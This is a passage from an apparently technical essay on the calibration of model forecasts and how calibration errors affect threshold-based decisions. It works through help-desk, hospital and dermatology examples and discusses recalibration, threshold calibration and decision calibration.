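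The check, which goes back to Alan Turing, averages the odds that the model gave against what actually happened in each case. If the model forecasts a 20% chance of payment, those odds are 4 when payment occurs and 0.25 when it doesn't. If the forecast is calibrated, the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, and it is also 1 for every other calibrated forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

| Model | AUROC | Check (1 if calibrated) | Loss per 1,000 complaints |
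|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 17% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 135.4 |
| Small language model, not trained on the task | 0.48 | 0.95 | 164.3 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.96 | 100.7 |
| Small language model trained on past outcomes | 0.80 | 1.70 | 82.7 |

A validator who relied on the check would accept the constant forecast and reject the best model. The best model's result of 1.70 comes mostly from a few confident forecasts that turned out wrong, and 1% of the complaints account for two-thirds of the total. This is a calibration fault, but it matters little at this threshold. The check is also a weak test of calibration, because the untrained small model passed despite giving payment an average chance of 26%, far above the true rate.

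Recalibration improved the 30-billion-parameter model's forecasts but not the decisions based on them. Before recalibration, its average forecast was 51%, about three times the true rate. Recalibration cut its Brier score from 0.364 to 0.137, but its loss per 1,000 complaints hardly changed, going from 100.2 to 100.7, and its AUROC stayed at 0.73. A logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on complaints from 2015 to 2018 and also recalibrated, had a loss of 90.0.

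### What calibration was meant to measure

A defender of calibration can reply that it was never meant to measure how informative a forecast is. According to *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013), DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid had all argued by 1982 that a calibrated forecaster may not be useful and that a second quality, refinement, is also needed. Among calibrated forecasters, the more refined ones give probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

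On this view, a calibrated constant forecast is not an objection to calibration, which serves a different purpose and serves it well. If the model that is right 80% of the time had reported 0.95 confidence on every ticket, the script would have acted on all of them, at a loss of 2 per ticket. A calibrated confidence of 0.8 sends the tickets to review instead, which reduces the loss to 1, and model A's extra information reduces it to 0.5.

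Calibration alone does not support some of its common uses. A low ECE is no reason to prefer one model over another, since any model can be given a low ECE using a labelled sample. Chidambaram and Ge therefore ask for a proper score to be reported beside every calibration figure. A calibrated confidence of 92% also doesn't mean that a particular prediction has a 92% chance of being right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found this confusion in research papers, including some that define calibrated scores as the true probabilities.

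The reply also doesn't cover the model with an ECE of 0.01. That model separates the bad tickets from the rest well, and its only fault is a calibration error of 20 percentage points on 5% of tickets. ECE makes this error look small because it averages over all tickets, regardless of where the threshold is.

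## Badly calibrated forecasts that serve decisions well

A calibration error can also be harmless. Suppose a model reports 0.99 confidence on a group of tickets and picks the right queue for 93% of them. If an error has a loss of 10 and a review has a loss of 1, the script should act without review when confidence is above 0.9. It therefore acts on these tickets, at an average loss of 0.7. This is higher than the 0.1 the forecasts implied, but there is no regret, because a calibrated confidence of 0.93 would have led to the same action.

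The error causes regret only if it changes the action. For this group, that happens when the threshold is between 0.93 and 0.99, which corresponds to a review loss between 0.1 and 0.7. A help desk with a review loss of 0.5 should review these tickets, but the inflated forecast leads it to act on them. Outside that range, the error causes no regret.

ECE poorly predicted the gain from recalibration in the hate-speech experiments, and it also poorly predicts the gain from adjusting a threshold. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) found a correlation of −0.09 between ECE and the improvement from tuning the threshold, across 540 paired runs on 45 classification tasks. The neural networks had the largest calibration error (0.086 on average, compared with 0.012 to 0.027 for the other models) and gained the least from tuning. The study measured improvement by F1, a score that combines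 precision and recall. The best threshold for F1 is usually below 0.5 even for a perfectly calibrated model, so part of the gain from tuning is unrelated to miscalibration.

### Moving the threshold

Errors that do cross the threshold can often be corrected without changing the forecasts. Suppose an underconfident model sorts 300 tickets into three groups of 100.

| Confidence shown | True accuracy | Loss per ticket from acting | Better action |
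|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 4 | Review |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 2 | Review |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Act |

The ECE is 0.23, which is very poor. With a threshold of 0.9, a script reviews all 300 tickets, for a loss of 300. If we lower the threshold to 0.58, the script acts on the last group and reviews the other two, for a loss of 100 + 100 + 50 = 250. Every decision is now correct, and perfectly calibrated forecasts of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 would lead to the same decisions at the 0.9 threshold.

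This works for any strictly increasing distortion. Let c(p) be the true accuracy of the cases shown with confidence p. If c never falls as p rises, a threshold on the model's own scale separates the cases with an accuracy of at least 0.9 from the rest. Acting above that threshold is the same policy as recalibrating the forecasts and acting above 0.9. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this and add that the two methods take the same effort, because both require an estimate of c.

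In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues provide a good test of this equivalence. They trained nine models on nine public datasets about fraud, direct marketing, customer churn and credit scoring. In one approach they recalibrated each model with isotonic regression and computed a single threshold from the average costs. In the other they left the forecasts alone and chose the threshold with the lowest cost on a validation set. They measured savings, the fraction by which a model cuts costs compared with the cheapest policy that treats every case alike. For all nine models, the two approaches had the same average savings to two decimal places.

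Some training methods deliberately apply an increasing distortion to the scores. If training gives wrong picks nine times the weight of right ones, to match the help desk's avoidable losses of 9 and 1, a pick with a true probability p of being right ideally gets the score p/(p + 9(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.9. These scores are far from calibrated, but the usual cutoff of 0.5 is now the right one. Vanderschueren and colleagues' logistic regression with cost weights saved 0.37 with a cutoff of 0.5, the same as with a fitted threshold. Applying the threshold calculated from the average costs to the same scores counts the costs twice, and it saved only 0.06.

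Moving the threshold fails if accuracy falls anywhere as confidence rises. If predictions are right 95% of the time at a confidence of 0.92 but only 80% of the time at 0.97, no single cutoff lets a user act on the first group and review the second. Recalibration can still help, but not with a method such as isotonic regression, which assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Language models can have this problem in an extreme form. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on the 30% it was most confident about.

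### When the order is enough

If the help desk has time to review exactly 50 tickets and every error has the same loss, its best choice is the 50 tickets whose picks are least likely to be right, because each review prevents an expected loss of 10 times the chance that the pick is wrong. A distortion that preserves the order of the model's probabilities leaves those tickets at the bottom of the list. The help desk therefore needs only a good ranking, with no threshold, labelled cases or probabilities, and a badly calibrated model can provide that ranking. The hosted model that Sharma and colleagues tested, for example, was underconfident on every question in their main suite but was best, or tied for best, at ranking its own errors on all of them.

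For the same reason, recalibration does little for such a queue. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares models against a perfect ranking, which puts every right answer above every wrong one. If a model is 80% accurate overall, a perfect ranking would let a user act on 80% of cases without error, or on 90% of cases with 89% accuracy. The paper breaks down a real model's shortfall from this ideal into several sources, including ranking error. In its experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. To improve the ranking, a method has to use more information about each case or combine several models.

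### Leaving the threshold where it was

A user who applies the standard threshold to distorted forecasts can make poor decisions even when the forecasts rank cases well. Suppose the model in the table were overconfident instead and gave its three groups confidences of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99. The ranking would be the same, but a script with a threshold of 0.9 would act on all 300 tickets, for a loss of 400 + 200 + 50 = 650. The help desk could have ignored the model's confidence and reviewed every ticket for a loss of 300.

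Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, studied this kind of harm in medicine. They simulated 500,000 patients at a time, computed the correct risks, and distorted them without changing their order, which left the AUROC unchanged. They scored the resulting decisions by net benefit, the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. The weight is the odds at the threshold, so a doctor who treats above a 20% risk counts a false positive as a quarter of a true positive. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one.

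Miscalibration always reduced net benefit in the simulations, and sometimes it made the model harmful. The model became harmful when it overestimated risk and the threshold was above the average rate of the disease, or when it underestimated risk and the threshold was below that rate. The overconfident help-desk model fits the first case, since its threshold of 0.9 is above its average accuracy of 0.78. Forecasts that were too close to the average rate never made a model harmful, because at worst they led to the same decisions as a blanket policy. Miscalibration did less damage when the model ranked patients well.

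Van Calster and Vickers found the same problem in a real model. They fitted it to 150 Norwegian patients treated with chemotherapy for testicular cancer, to predict whether the remaining lymph tissue was benign, in which case surgery would bring no benefit. On 315 patients in Indiana, the AUROC was 0.77, down from 0.85, and the forecasts were too extreme. At thresholds up to 0.15, the model did worse than assuming that everyone had benign tissue, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it did worse than assuming that nobody did. Recalibration removed the harm, although they recalibrated and tested the model on the same patients.

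### What a fitted threshold leaves out

We could choose 0.58 for the help desk only because we knew the true accuracies. In practice that takes labelled cases, and without them the user must guess how wrong the forecasts might be. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) derive the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret for someone who knows only a limit on the calibration error. Suppose no forecast is off by more than 0.15. A ticket shown as 0.95 then has a true rate between 0.80 and 1. Both ends of this range are 0.10 from the threshold of 0.9, so acting and reviewing have the same worst-case regret, and 0.95 becomes the new threshold. With a limit of 0.10 or less the threshold stays at 0.9, and with a limit of 0.20 the help desk should review everything. In general, only thresholds close to 0 or 1 need to move.

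Rothblum and Yona tested this kind of cautious threshold on forecasts of death after traumatic brain injury, using data on 2,159 patients. It improved decisions when the model had little training data. With more data, assuming a large calibration error made the threshold too cautious and the decisions worse, so the method depends on setting a realistic limit on that error.

A fitted threshold also holds for only one ratio of costs. If reviewers get busier and the loss from a review rises to 3, the help desk should act whenever the true accuracy is above 0.7, which includes the tickets shown as 0.55. The old cutoff of 0.58 still sends them to review, at a loss of 3 instead of 2, and finding a new cutoff means going back to the labelled cases. With calibrated forecasts, the user only has to compute 0.7. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this property of calibrated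 classifiers immensely useful, and points out that it also covers changes in how common each class is. (A cutoff fitted on one population can fail on the next, and so can a recalibration.)

The distorted forecasts also don't give a reliable estimate of the loss in advance. They put the loss from acting on the best group at 4 per ticket, when it is 0.5. The labelled cases give the correct loss for the mix of tickets they came from, but if the mix changes, a manager can't use the forecasts to update the budget.

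The most serious limit arises when cases have different stakes. Suppose a reviewer has time for one of two tickets. The model's pick for the first is right with probability 0.95, and an error would mean a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 5. The pick for the second is right with probability 0.6, and an error would mean a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 4. The reviewer should take the first ticket, but ranking by lowest confidence puts the second first. Multiplying each error probability by its loss solves this only if the probabilities are correct. If the model reports 0.97 for the first ticket and 0.6 for the second, the expected losses come out as 3 and 4, and the reviewer wrongly takes the second ticket, even though the distortion hasn't changed the order of the confidences.

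*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) makes the same point and combines well-calibrated probabilities with an estimate of each case's cost. Costs also differ from case to case in Vanderschueren and colleagues' datasets, where a missed fraud, for example, costs the amount of the transaction. One fitted threshold can therefore be compared with a separate threshold for each case, computed from that case's costs. The table gives average savings for three of their models.

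| Model | Brier score before and after recalibration | Threshold per case, original forecasts | Threshold per case, recalibrated | One fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary training | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, weighted by cost | 0.16, 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Boosted trees, trained to minimise cost | 0.19, 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

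The ordinary neural network was already well calibrated, and per-case thresholds saved more than any single threshold could. The weighted logistic regression was badly calibrated, and per-case thresholds did poorly until it was recalibrated. Recalibration more than halved the Brier score of the boosted trees but reduced their savings, which suggests that better probabilities do not always help. The reduction was small, though, and recalibration raised the savings of a neural network trained in the same way from 0.36 to 0.39.

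### Recalibrating or moving the threshold

Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend estimating the regret for the actual decision before changing anything. If little of it comes from miscalibration, neither fix will help much. Methods that reduce grouping loss may help, but in their experiments one took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The researchers also consider the cost and risk of replacing a model already in use.

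When miscalibration is the main problem, the choice between recalibrating the forecasts and changing the decision threshold depends on what else the forecasts are for. For one decision with fixed costs and a rising calibration curve, both fixes lead to the same actions and need similar data, and changing the threshold is simpler. Recalibration is better if the costs may change, if stakes differ between cases, or if somebody needs to predict the loss. It should usually be the default, since the same labelled cases then serve more purposes.

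Whoever recalibrates a model should tell its existing users. If the vendor of the underconfident model corrected its forecasts to 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, a help desk still using the 0.58 threshold it had fitted to the old forecasts would act on all 300 tickets, and its loss would rise from 250 to 650.

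## Threshold calibration for decisions with a cutoff

In the help-desk examples, the model forecasts a yes/no outcome: whether its pick is right. Other models forecast a quantity, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital, and the user acts based on whether that quantity is likely to fall below a cutoff. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, asked what kind of calibration lets such users predict their losses. In their setting, the model gives a full distribution F for each patient, where F(y) is the forecast chance that the stay lasts at most y days.

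The usual requirement for these forecasts is average calibration, which means that for every c, outcomes fall below the forecast's c-quantile a fraction c of the time. Half of all stays should be shorter than their forecast median, and 90% shorter than their forecast 90% quantile. In symbols, Pr[F(Y) ≤ c] = c, where Y is the actual stay.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a hospital decides, when a patient arrives, whether to book the same bed for someone else in three days. It loses 6 if it books the bed and the first patient is still there, and 4 if the bed is free but not booked. If the patient has probability p of leaving within three days, booking has the lower expected loss when 6(1 − p) < 4p, or p > 0.6. The cutoff on the length of stay is three days, and the action threshold on p is 0.6.

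Half of the patients are routine cases and half are complex. Within each range in the table, every length of stay is equally likely.

| | Routine patients | Complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast stay | 0 to 4 days | 2 to 10 days |
| Actual stay | 2 to 4 days | 2 to 6 days |
| Forecast chance of leaving within 3 days | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Share who leave within 3 days | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Action | Book | Don't book |
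| Loss computed from the forecasts | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 |
| Loss incurred | 0.50 × 6 = 3 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 |

These forecasts have average calibration. Every routine patient stays longer than the forecast median of 2 days, and every complex patient leaves before the forecast median of 6 days, so half of all stays are below their forecast median. The errors also cancel at every other quantile. But the booking rule treats the two groups differently, and the errors don't cancel within either group. The hospital expects a loss of 1 per patient and incurs a loss of 2. It also has regret, because leaving the routine patients' beds unbooked would reduce the loss on those patients from 3 to 2 each.

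### Calibration on each side of the threshold

Threshold calibration requires average calibration on both sides of any split that a cutoff rule could make. Formally,

Pr[F(Y) ≤ c | F(y₀) ≤ α] = c for every cutoff y₀, every threshold α and every c.

The same equation then also holds for the cases with F(y₀) > α. In the example, a cutoff of 3 days and a threshold of 0.6 select the complex patients. All of their stays are below the forecast median, when only half should be.

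The condition leads to accurate losses in three steps.

1. If it holds for every α, it also holds for the patients whose F(y₀) lies between two neighbouring values of α. We can therefore apply it to just those patients whose forecast chance of leaving within three days is 0.75.
2. For these patients, three days is the forecast's 75% quantile. The condition with c = 0.75 means that 75% of them leave within three days, which is what the forecasts implied.
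3. The loss of a cutoff rule depends on only two rates, the share of patients whose beds the hospital books too early and the share whose beds it leaves empty. The forecasts give both rates correctly, so the computed loss is correct for any losses and any threshold.

The chances of leaving within three days are then calibrated like any yes/no forecast, so the hospital has no regrets either. Sahoo and colleagues prove that threshold calibration is necessary as well as sufficient for accurate losses over all cutoff rules and losses. A hospital that only ever cares about three days needs less, namely a calibrated chance of leaving within three days. The full condition is for a provider who doesn't know which cutoffs its users will choose. (Decisions among three or more actions need a different condition.)

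Distribution calibration would also be enough. It requires that, among patients with the same forecast distribution F, lengths of stay are distributed according to F. This is hard to achieve from a limited sample because a model rarely produces the same distribution twice.

### Recalibrating one split at a time

Sahoo and colleagues start from any forecasting model and a set of labelled cases, and repeat four steps.

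1. For each cutoff and threshold, split the cases in two and measure how far each side is from average calibration.
2. Take the split with the largest total error.
3. On each side of it, use isotonic regression to learn how often outcomes really fall below each forecast quantile, and correct the forecasts accordingly.
4. Stop when no split has an error above a chosen limit ε.

Each round brings the forecasts closer to the true distributions by at least a fixed amount that depends on ε, so the procedure ends within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². This proof does not account for sampling error, and experiments are needed to test whether the corrections carry over to new cases.

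In the hospital example, one round is enough. Splitting the patients into routine and complex cases and correcting each group changes the forecasts to 2–4 days for routine patients and 2–6 days for complex ones. The chances of leaving within three days become 0.50 and 0.25, so the hospital doesn't book any of their beds. Both the computed loss and the actual loss are 1.5 per patient.

The main experiment used data from 26,089 intensive care stays, with forecasts based on measurements from each patient's first 24 hours. Sahoo and colleagues simulated 2,500 decision-makers by combining 50 cutoffs with 50 ratios between the losses from the two kinds of error. The two losses always added up to 10. They measured the reliability gap, which is the absolute difference between the average loss computed from the forecasts and the average loss incurred. They tested one model that could produce only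 bell curves and another that could produce a more flexible mixture of two curves.

| Recalibration | Bell curves: gap | Bell curves: loss | Flexible curves: gap | Flexible curves: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.189 | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Average | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.165 |
| Threshold | 0.017 | 0.170 | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| Distribution | 0.033 | 0.173 | 0.077 | 0.188 |

Threshold calibration gave the most accurate loss predictions with both models. Its advantage over average calibration was modest, since the gaps varied by about 0.005 between runs, and it didn't reduce the loss itself any further. On a benchmark of protein measurements, threshold calibration consistently helped the bell-curve model, but average calibration did not. Distribution calibration worsened both the loss predictions and the loss itself for the flexible model, probably because too few patients had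 similar forecasts to learn a correction from.

The resource-allocation experiment used satellite images to forecast household wealth at 4,191 locations in six African countries, with aid going to places where wealth was likely to fall below a cutoff. Threshold calibration again produced the smallest gap without increasing the loss.

### Cutoffs on a yes/no forecast

For a yes/no outcome, the forecast is a single probability, and the user needs ordinary calibration. This is hard to verify when few cases share the same forecast. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a method can guarantee a low expected calibration error (ECE) for all possible data only if its forecasts usually take a limited number of distinct values.

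They propose measuring calibration over ranges of forecasts. For any range, add up outcome minus forecast for the cases inside it, and divide by the number of all cases. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute result over all ranges:

largest over intervals I of |E[(Y − f) × 1{f in I}]|,

where f is the forecast and the last factor is 1 for cases inside the range and 0 for the others.

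We can compute the cutoff calibration error for the 100 tickets in the ECE table by giving each ticket its bin's average confidence. These confidences imply 47.5 right picks in the high bin, 25.5 in the middle bin and 12 in the low bin, and the actual counts were 46, 21 and 14. The range with the largest gap covers the high and middle bins, which together had 6 fewer right picks than implied, so the cutoff calibration error is 6/100, or 0.06. ECE is always at least as large, and here it is 0.08.

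A range contains many cases, so we can estimate its error by averaging over them. With n labelled cases, the estimate is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, for any model and data. This guarantee is weak in practice. At 95% probability, 10,000 cases give a margin of 0.22, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 200,000 cases. The true sampling error is probably much smaller than the proved limit.

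### Which changes of rule it covers

If the cutoff calibration error is small, moving the threshold can't reduce the loss by much. With the earlier review loss of 2, for example, the threshold is 0.80 and the script wrongly acts on the middle bin. Raising the threshold to 0.90 changes the action only for the middle bin, whose forecasts lie between the two values. The error over that range is 0.045. The two avoidable losses, 8 and 2, add up to 10, so the change can reduce the loss by at most 10 × 0.045 = 0.45 per ticket in the batch. The actual reduction is 0.30.

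Any move of the threshold affects a single range of forecasts in this way, so no other threshold can save more than 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 per ticket. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit twice as large, which also covers rules that act on low forecasts instead of high ones. Their limit doesn't cover rules that switch between acting and not acting more than once as the forecast rises, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, which they argue nobody would do.

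The restriction matters when errors alternate. Suppose a model spreads its tickets evenly over the confidences 0.70, 0.72 and so on up to 0.88, and is overconfident by 0.10 at one value and underconfident by 0.10 at the next. ECE is 0.10, but the cutoff calibration error is only 0.01 because neighbouring errors cancel. ECE is larger because it also covers programs that treat every second value differently, which could in principle exploit this pattern.

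Gopalan and colleagues consider the largest regret, over all bounded losses, against rules that keep the order of the forecasts. They show that this regret and the cutoff calibration error bound each other, up to a square and a constant factor. If the rules may switch back and forth a limited number of times, a similar error computed over several ranges at once replaces the cutoff calibration error.

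A calibration measure can be easy to estimate and still miss errors that matter at a cutoff. One example is distance from calibration, the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event occurs in 75% of cases, and a model forecasts 0.749 whenever it will occur and 0.751 whenever it won't. Changing every forecast to 0.75 would make the model calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But a user with a threshold of 0.75 gets every case wrong. The cutoff calibration error reflects this failure, with a value of about 0.19.

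Two common recalibration methods also differ on this measure. With isotonic regression, the cutoff calibration error approaches zero as the number of labelled cases grows, whatever the data. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, can leave a model miscalibrated even with unlimited data if the true curve has another shape.

### Comparing neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, use neither bins nor ranges. They sort the cases by forecast, multiply each case's error (outcome minus forecast) by the next case's error, and average the products. Suppose two neighbouring tickets both have a confidence of about 0.85. If 85% of such picks are right, the errors and their products both average zero. If only 70% are right, the errors average −0.15 and the products average 0.0225, the square of −0.15.

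This measure, rankECE, therefore estimates the average squared calibration gap. Its average value never exceeds the average squared gap, and is close to it unless the gap changes very erratically from one forecast to the next. In tests on four pretrained sentiment classifiers, rankECE was closer to the squared gap than the usual binned estimates.

RankECE gives decision-makers a guarantee similar to that of cutoff calibration, but it requires the gap to vary smoothly enough for neighbouring forecasts to be comparable. For a two-action decision whose avoidable losses add up to 1, regret is at most ECE, and ECE is at most the square root of the average squared gap. A small rankECE therefore limits the regret against every rule that uses only the forecast, including rules that switch back and forth between the two actions. Because of the square root, the limit is less strict than it looks, and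 a rankECE of 0.01 allows an ECE of 0.10.

### Moving the threshold when the error is only bounded

Users without labelled cases can fall back on Rothblum and Yona's threshold, which minimises worst-case regret. If no forecast is off by more than α, the usual threshold t stays the same when it lies between α and 1 − α. If t is above 1 − α, it rises to 2t − (1 − α), capped at 1, and the rule for t below α mirrors this one. With t = 0.9 and α = 0.15, the adjusted threshold is 0.95, as in the earlier help-desk example.

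A limit on ECE gives less protection, because the whole error may fall on a few cases. Above 1 − α the cautious threshold is then αt/(1 − t), again capped at 1. Take t = 0.9 and an ECE of up to 0.105, which gives 0.105 × 9 = 0.945. Two worst cases balance at this value:

- The model gives a ninth of the tickets a confidence just above 0.945 and is wrong on all of them. This uses up the ECE limit, since 0.945/9 = 0.105. Acting on these tickets wastes 9 each, or 1 per ticket in the batch.
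- The model gives every ticket a confidence just below 0.945 and is always right. Reviewing them wastes 1 per ticket.

A lower threshold would make the first case worse, and a higher one would not improve the second, because that case already assumes that every review is unnecessary.

The adjustment is close to all or nothing. For the help desk, the threshold stays at 0.9 for any ECE up to 0.10, but by 0.111 it has reached 1, so every ticket is reviewed. A user who knows only the ECE limit can compare it with 1 − t, the distance from the threshold to 1. If the limit is clearly larger, the worst-case argument favours ignoring the model. The adjusted threshold minimises worst-case regret but does not guarantee any particular error rate among the tickets that go through.

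In the brain-injury data, basing the threshold on a limit on ECE improved decisions slightly, while basing it on a limit on the largest error often made them worse. Rothblum and Yona gave each method the model's actual error on the test patients and repeated the comparison over 100 random splits. Few patients had a high forecast risk, so the errors in that group were large, which made the largest-error method too cautious about low-risk patients as well.

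A model trained without data on which patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen was less well calibrated for those patients, and at some thresholds it led to worse decisions than using no model. A cautious threshold with an ECE limit of 0.2 effectively removed this harm. But with that limit, the formula replaces the model with a blanket policy for many decisions, treating nearly everyone when the usual threshold is below about 0.17 and no one when it is above about 0.83.

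## Decision calibration and loss-specific calibration

A model classifies photographs of skin spots. For one kind of photograph, it gives a 60% chance of a mole, 35% of a wart and 5% of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A doctor can treat the spot, with a loss of 1 whatever it is, or leave it alone, with a loss of 10 if it is melanoma.

| | Forecast | True rate among these patients |
|---|---|---|
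| Mole | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wart | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Expected loss without treatment | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The model's top answer is "mole" with a confidence of 0.6, and it is right 60% of the time, so the model is confidence calibrated on these patients. The doctor compares an expected loss of 0.5 for not treating with 1 for treating, doesn't treat, and incurs an average loss of 3.5. The decision depends on the probability of melanoma, but confidence calibration constrains only the top probability. A yes/no outcome has only one probability to get right, but with three or more classes, a guarantee for the doctor needs a stronger kind of calibration.

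### Calibrating every class

Classwise calibration applies the yes/no condition to each class separately. Among the cases where melanoma gets a probability of 0.05, 5% should be melanomas, and the same should hold for moles and warts. This would rule out the error above, but errors can remain when a decision depends on several classes at once. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients and a fourth condition, keratosis, a rough patch that can turn into cancer.

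| | Group 1: forecast | Group 1: true | Group 2: forecast | Group 2: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wart | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mole | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Keratosis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss without treatment | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The last row assumes a loss of 10 for an untreated melanoma and 2 for an untreated keratosis. The forecasts are classwise calibrated because they give melanoma a probability of 0.1 in both groups, melanoma occurs in 10% of patients overall, and the errors for warts also cancel. But if treatment has a loss of 1.5, the doctor treats group 2 and does not treat group 1, which is the wrong choice for both.

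Distribution calibration excludes this case too. It requires each condition to occur at its stated rate among patients who get the same full list of probabilities, so 10% of group 1 would need to have melanoma. Under distribution calibration, both guarantees from the yes/no case hold for every loss table.

Checking distribution calibration takes a lot of data. A model that rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth can give 66 different forecasts for three classes and 8,008 for seven. With 100 labelled photographs for each forecast, a check for seven classes would need about 800,000. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) points out that the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and so does the sample that existing methods need.

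### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, avoid this cost by asking only for what a decision-maker would notice. A forecaster states a set of loss functions. The forecasts have decision calibration for that set if

average of ℓ(δ(p), Ŷ) = average of ℓ(δ(p), Y)

for every loss function ℓ in the set and every rule δ that is the best response for some loss function in the set. Here p is the forecast, Y is the real outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast. The left side is the loss that a user can compute in advance, and the right side is the loss they incur. The rule and the loss function need not belong together, so the equation must also hold when one clinic applies another clinic's rule and counts the result with its own losses.

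For any clinic whose loss function is in the set, this means that the clinic's estimate of its own loss is accurate and that it can't do better by adopting another clinic's rule. The second result has the same proof as "no regrets" for a yes/no outcome, since the forecasts give the correct loss for both rules and no rule has a lower computed loss than the best response.

In the first table, suppose a second clinic has a lower treatment loss of 0.4. Its best response to the forecast is to treat, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. The first clinic would reduce its loss from 3.5 to 1 by copying the second, so the forecasts aren't decision calibrated for these two loss functions. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first clinic's regret "type regret", because the clinic gains by acting as if it were a different type of clinic.

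Zhao and colleagues also proved that each older kind of calibration is the same as decision calibration for a particular set of loss functions.

| Kind of calibration | Decisions it covers |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Give an answer or abstain, if every wrong answer has the same loss and abstaining has a fixed loss |
| Classwise | Say yes, say no or abstain about one class at a time, with any losses for the two kinds of mistake |
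| Distribution | Every decision |

In the first row, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of β, so the best response is to answer when confidence is above 1 − β. Abstaining has the same loss under any outcome, so the forecast loss can be wrong only for cases above the threshold. Decision calibration for every β therefore means that average confidence equals accuracy among the cases above each threshold. Comparing two neighbouring thresholds shows that average confidence also equals accuracy in the narrow range between them, which is confidence calibration.

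The help desk's choice between routing a ticket and reviewing it is a decision of this kind only if all wrong queues are equally bad. The guarantees failed for misrouted security incidents because some wrong queues are worse than others. The doctor's decision isn't of this kind either, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing a wart.

### Calibrating for one known loss

A clinic that knows its loss table needs less than any of this. Its loss function sorts the patients into groups that get the same action, and the average forecast in each group must match the real rates in that group. Loss-specific calibration is the condition that, for every action a and every class,

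average of (Y − p) over the cases whose best response is a = 0,

where Y is 1 if the case belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and p is the forecast for that class. Several recent papers use the name "decision calibration" for this condition too. With three actions and seven classes it consists of 21 averages, compared with the 8,008 separate forecasts that distribution calibration might have to cover. The forecasts can still be wrong for many patients, as long as the errors cancel within each group.

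Loss-specific calibration removes swap regret by the argument Foster and Vohra used for players in a game, except that it groups patients by the action they get instead of grouping rounds by the player's move. The doctor's action for each group is the best response to the group's average forecast, which equals the real rates. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) applies this argument to forecasts made one after another. The forecaster must meet one condition for each action of each user, so serving 50 clinics with three actions each means meeting 150 conditions.

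The guarantee weakens gradually if the match is only approximate. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) warns that a slight error in the average forecast can point to the wrong action. If the average forecast for melanoma in the untreated group is 0.099 and the real rate is 0.101, treatment is the better action, but the doctor's regret is only 0.01 per patient in that group. Tang, Fang and colleagues prove that, in general, if the averages above, taken over all patients, are off by at most ε, swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L measures how strongly the loss depends on the outcome. For the doctor, with two actions and L = 10, an ε of 0.01 limits the regret to 0.4 per patient.

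### Why one loss function is not enough for the original definition

The 2021 definition does not give the same result when applied to a set with only one loss function. The no-regret clause then compares the user's best-response rule only with itself, so it always holds. The definition therefore requires only that the total computed loss be correct, and errors under one action can cancel errors under another.

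Say that a rash is either eczema or a fungal infection, that each has its own cream, and that the wrong cream has a loss of 10. Two equally large groups of patients get these forecasts:

| Forecast of fungus | True rate | Cream chosen | Computed loss | Real loss | Real loss with the other cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Eczema | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Antifungal | 4 | 2 | 8 |

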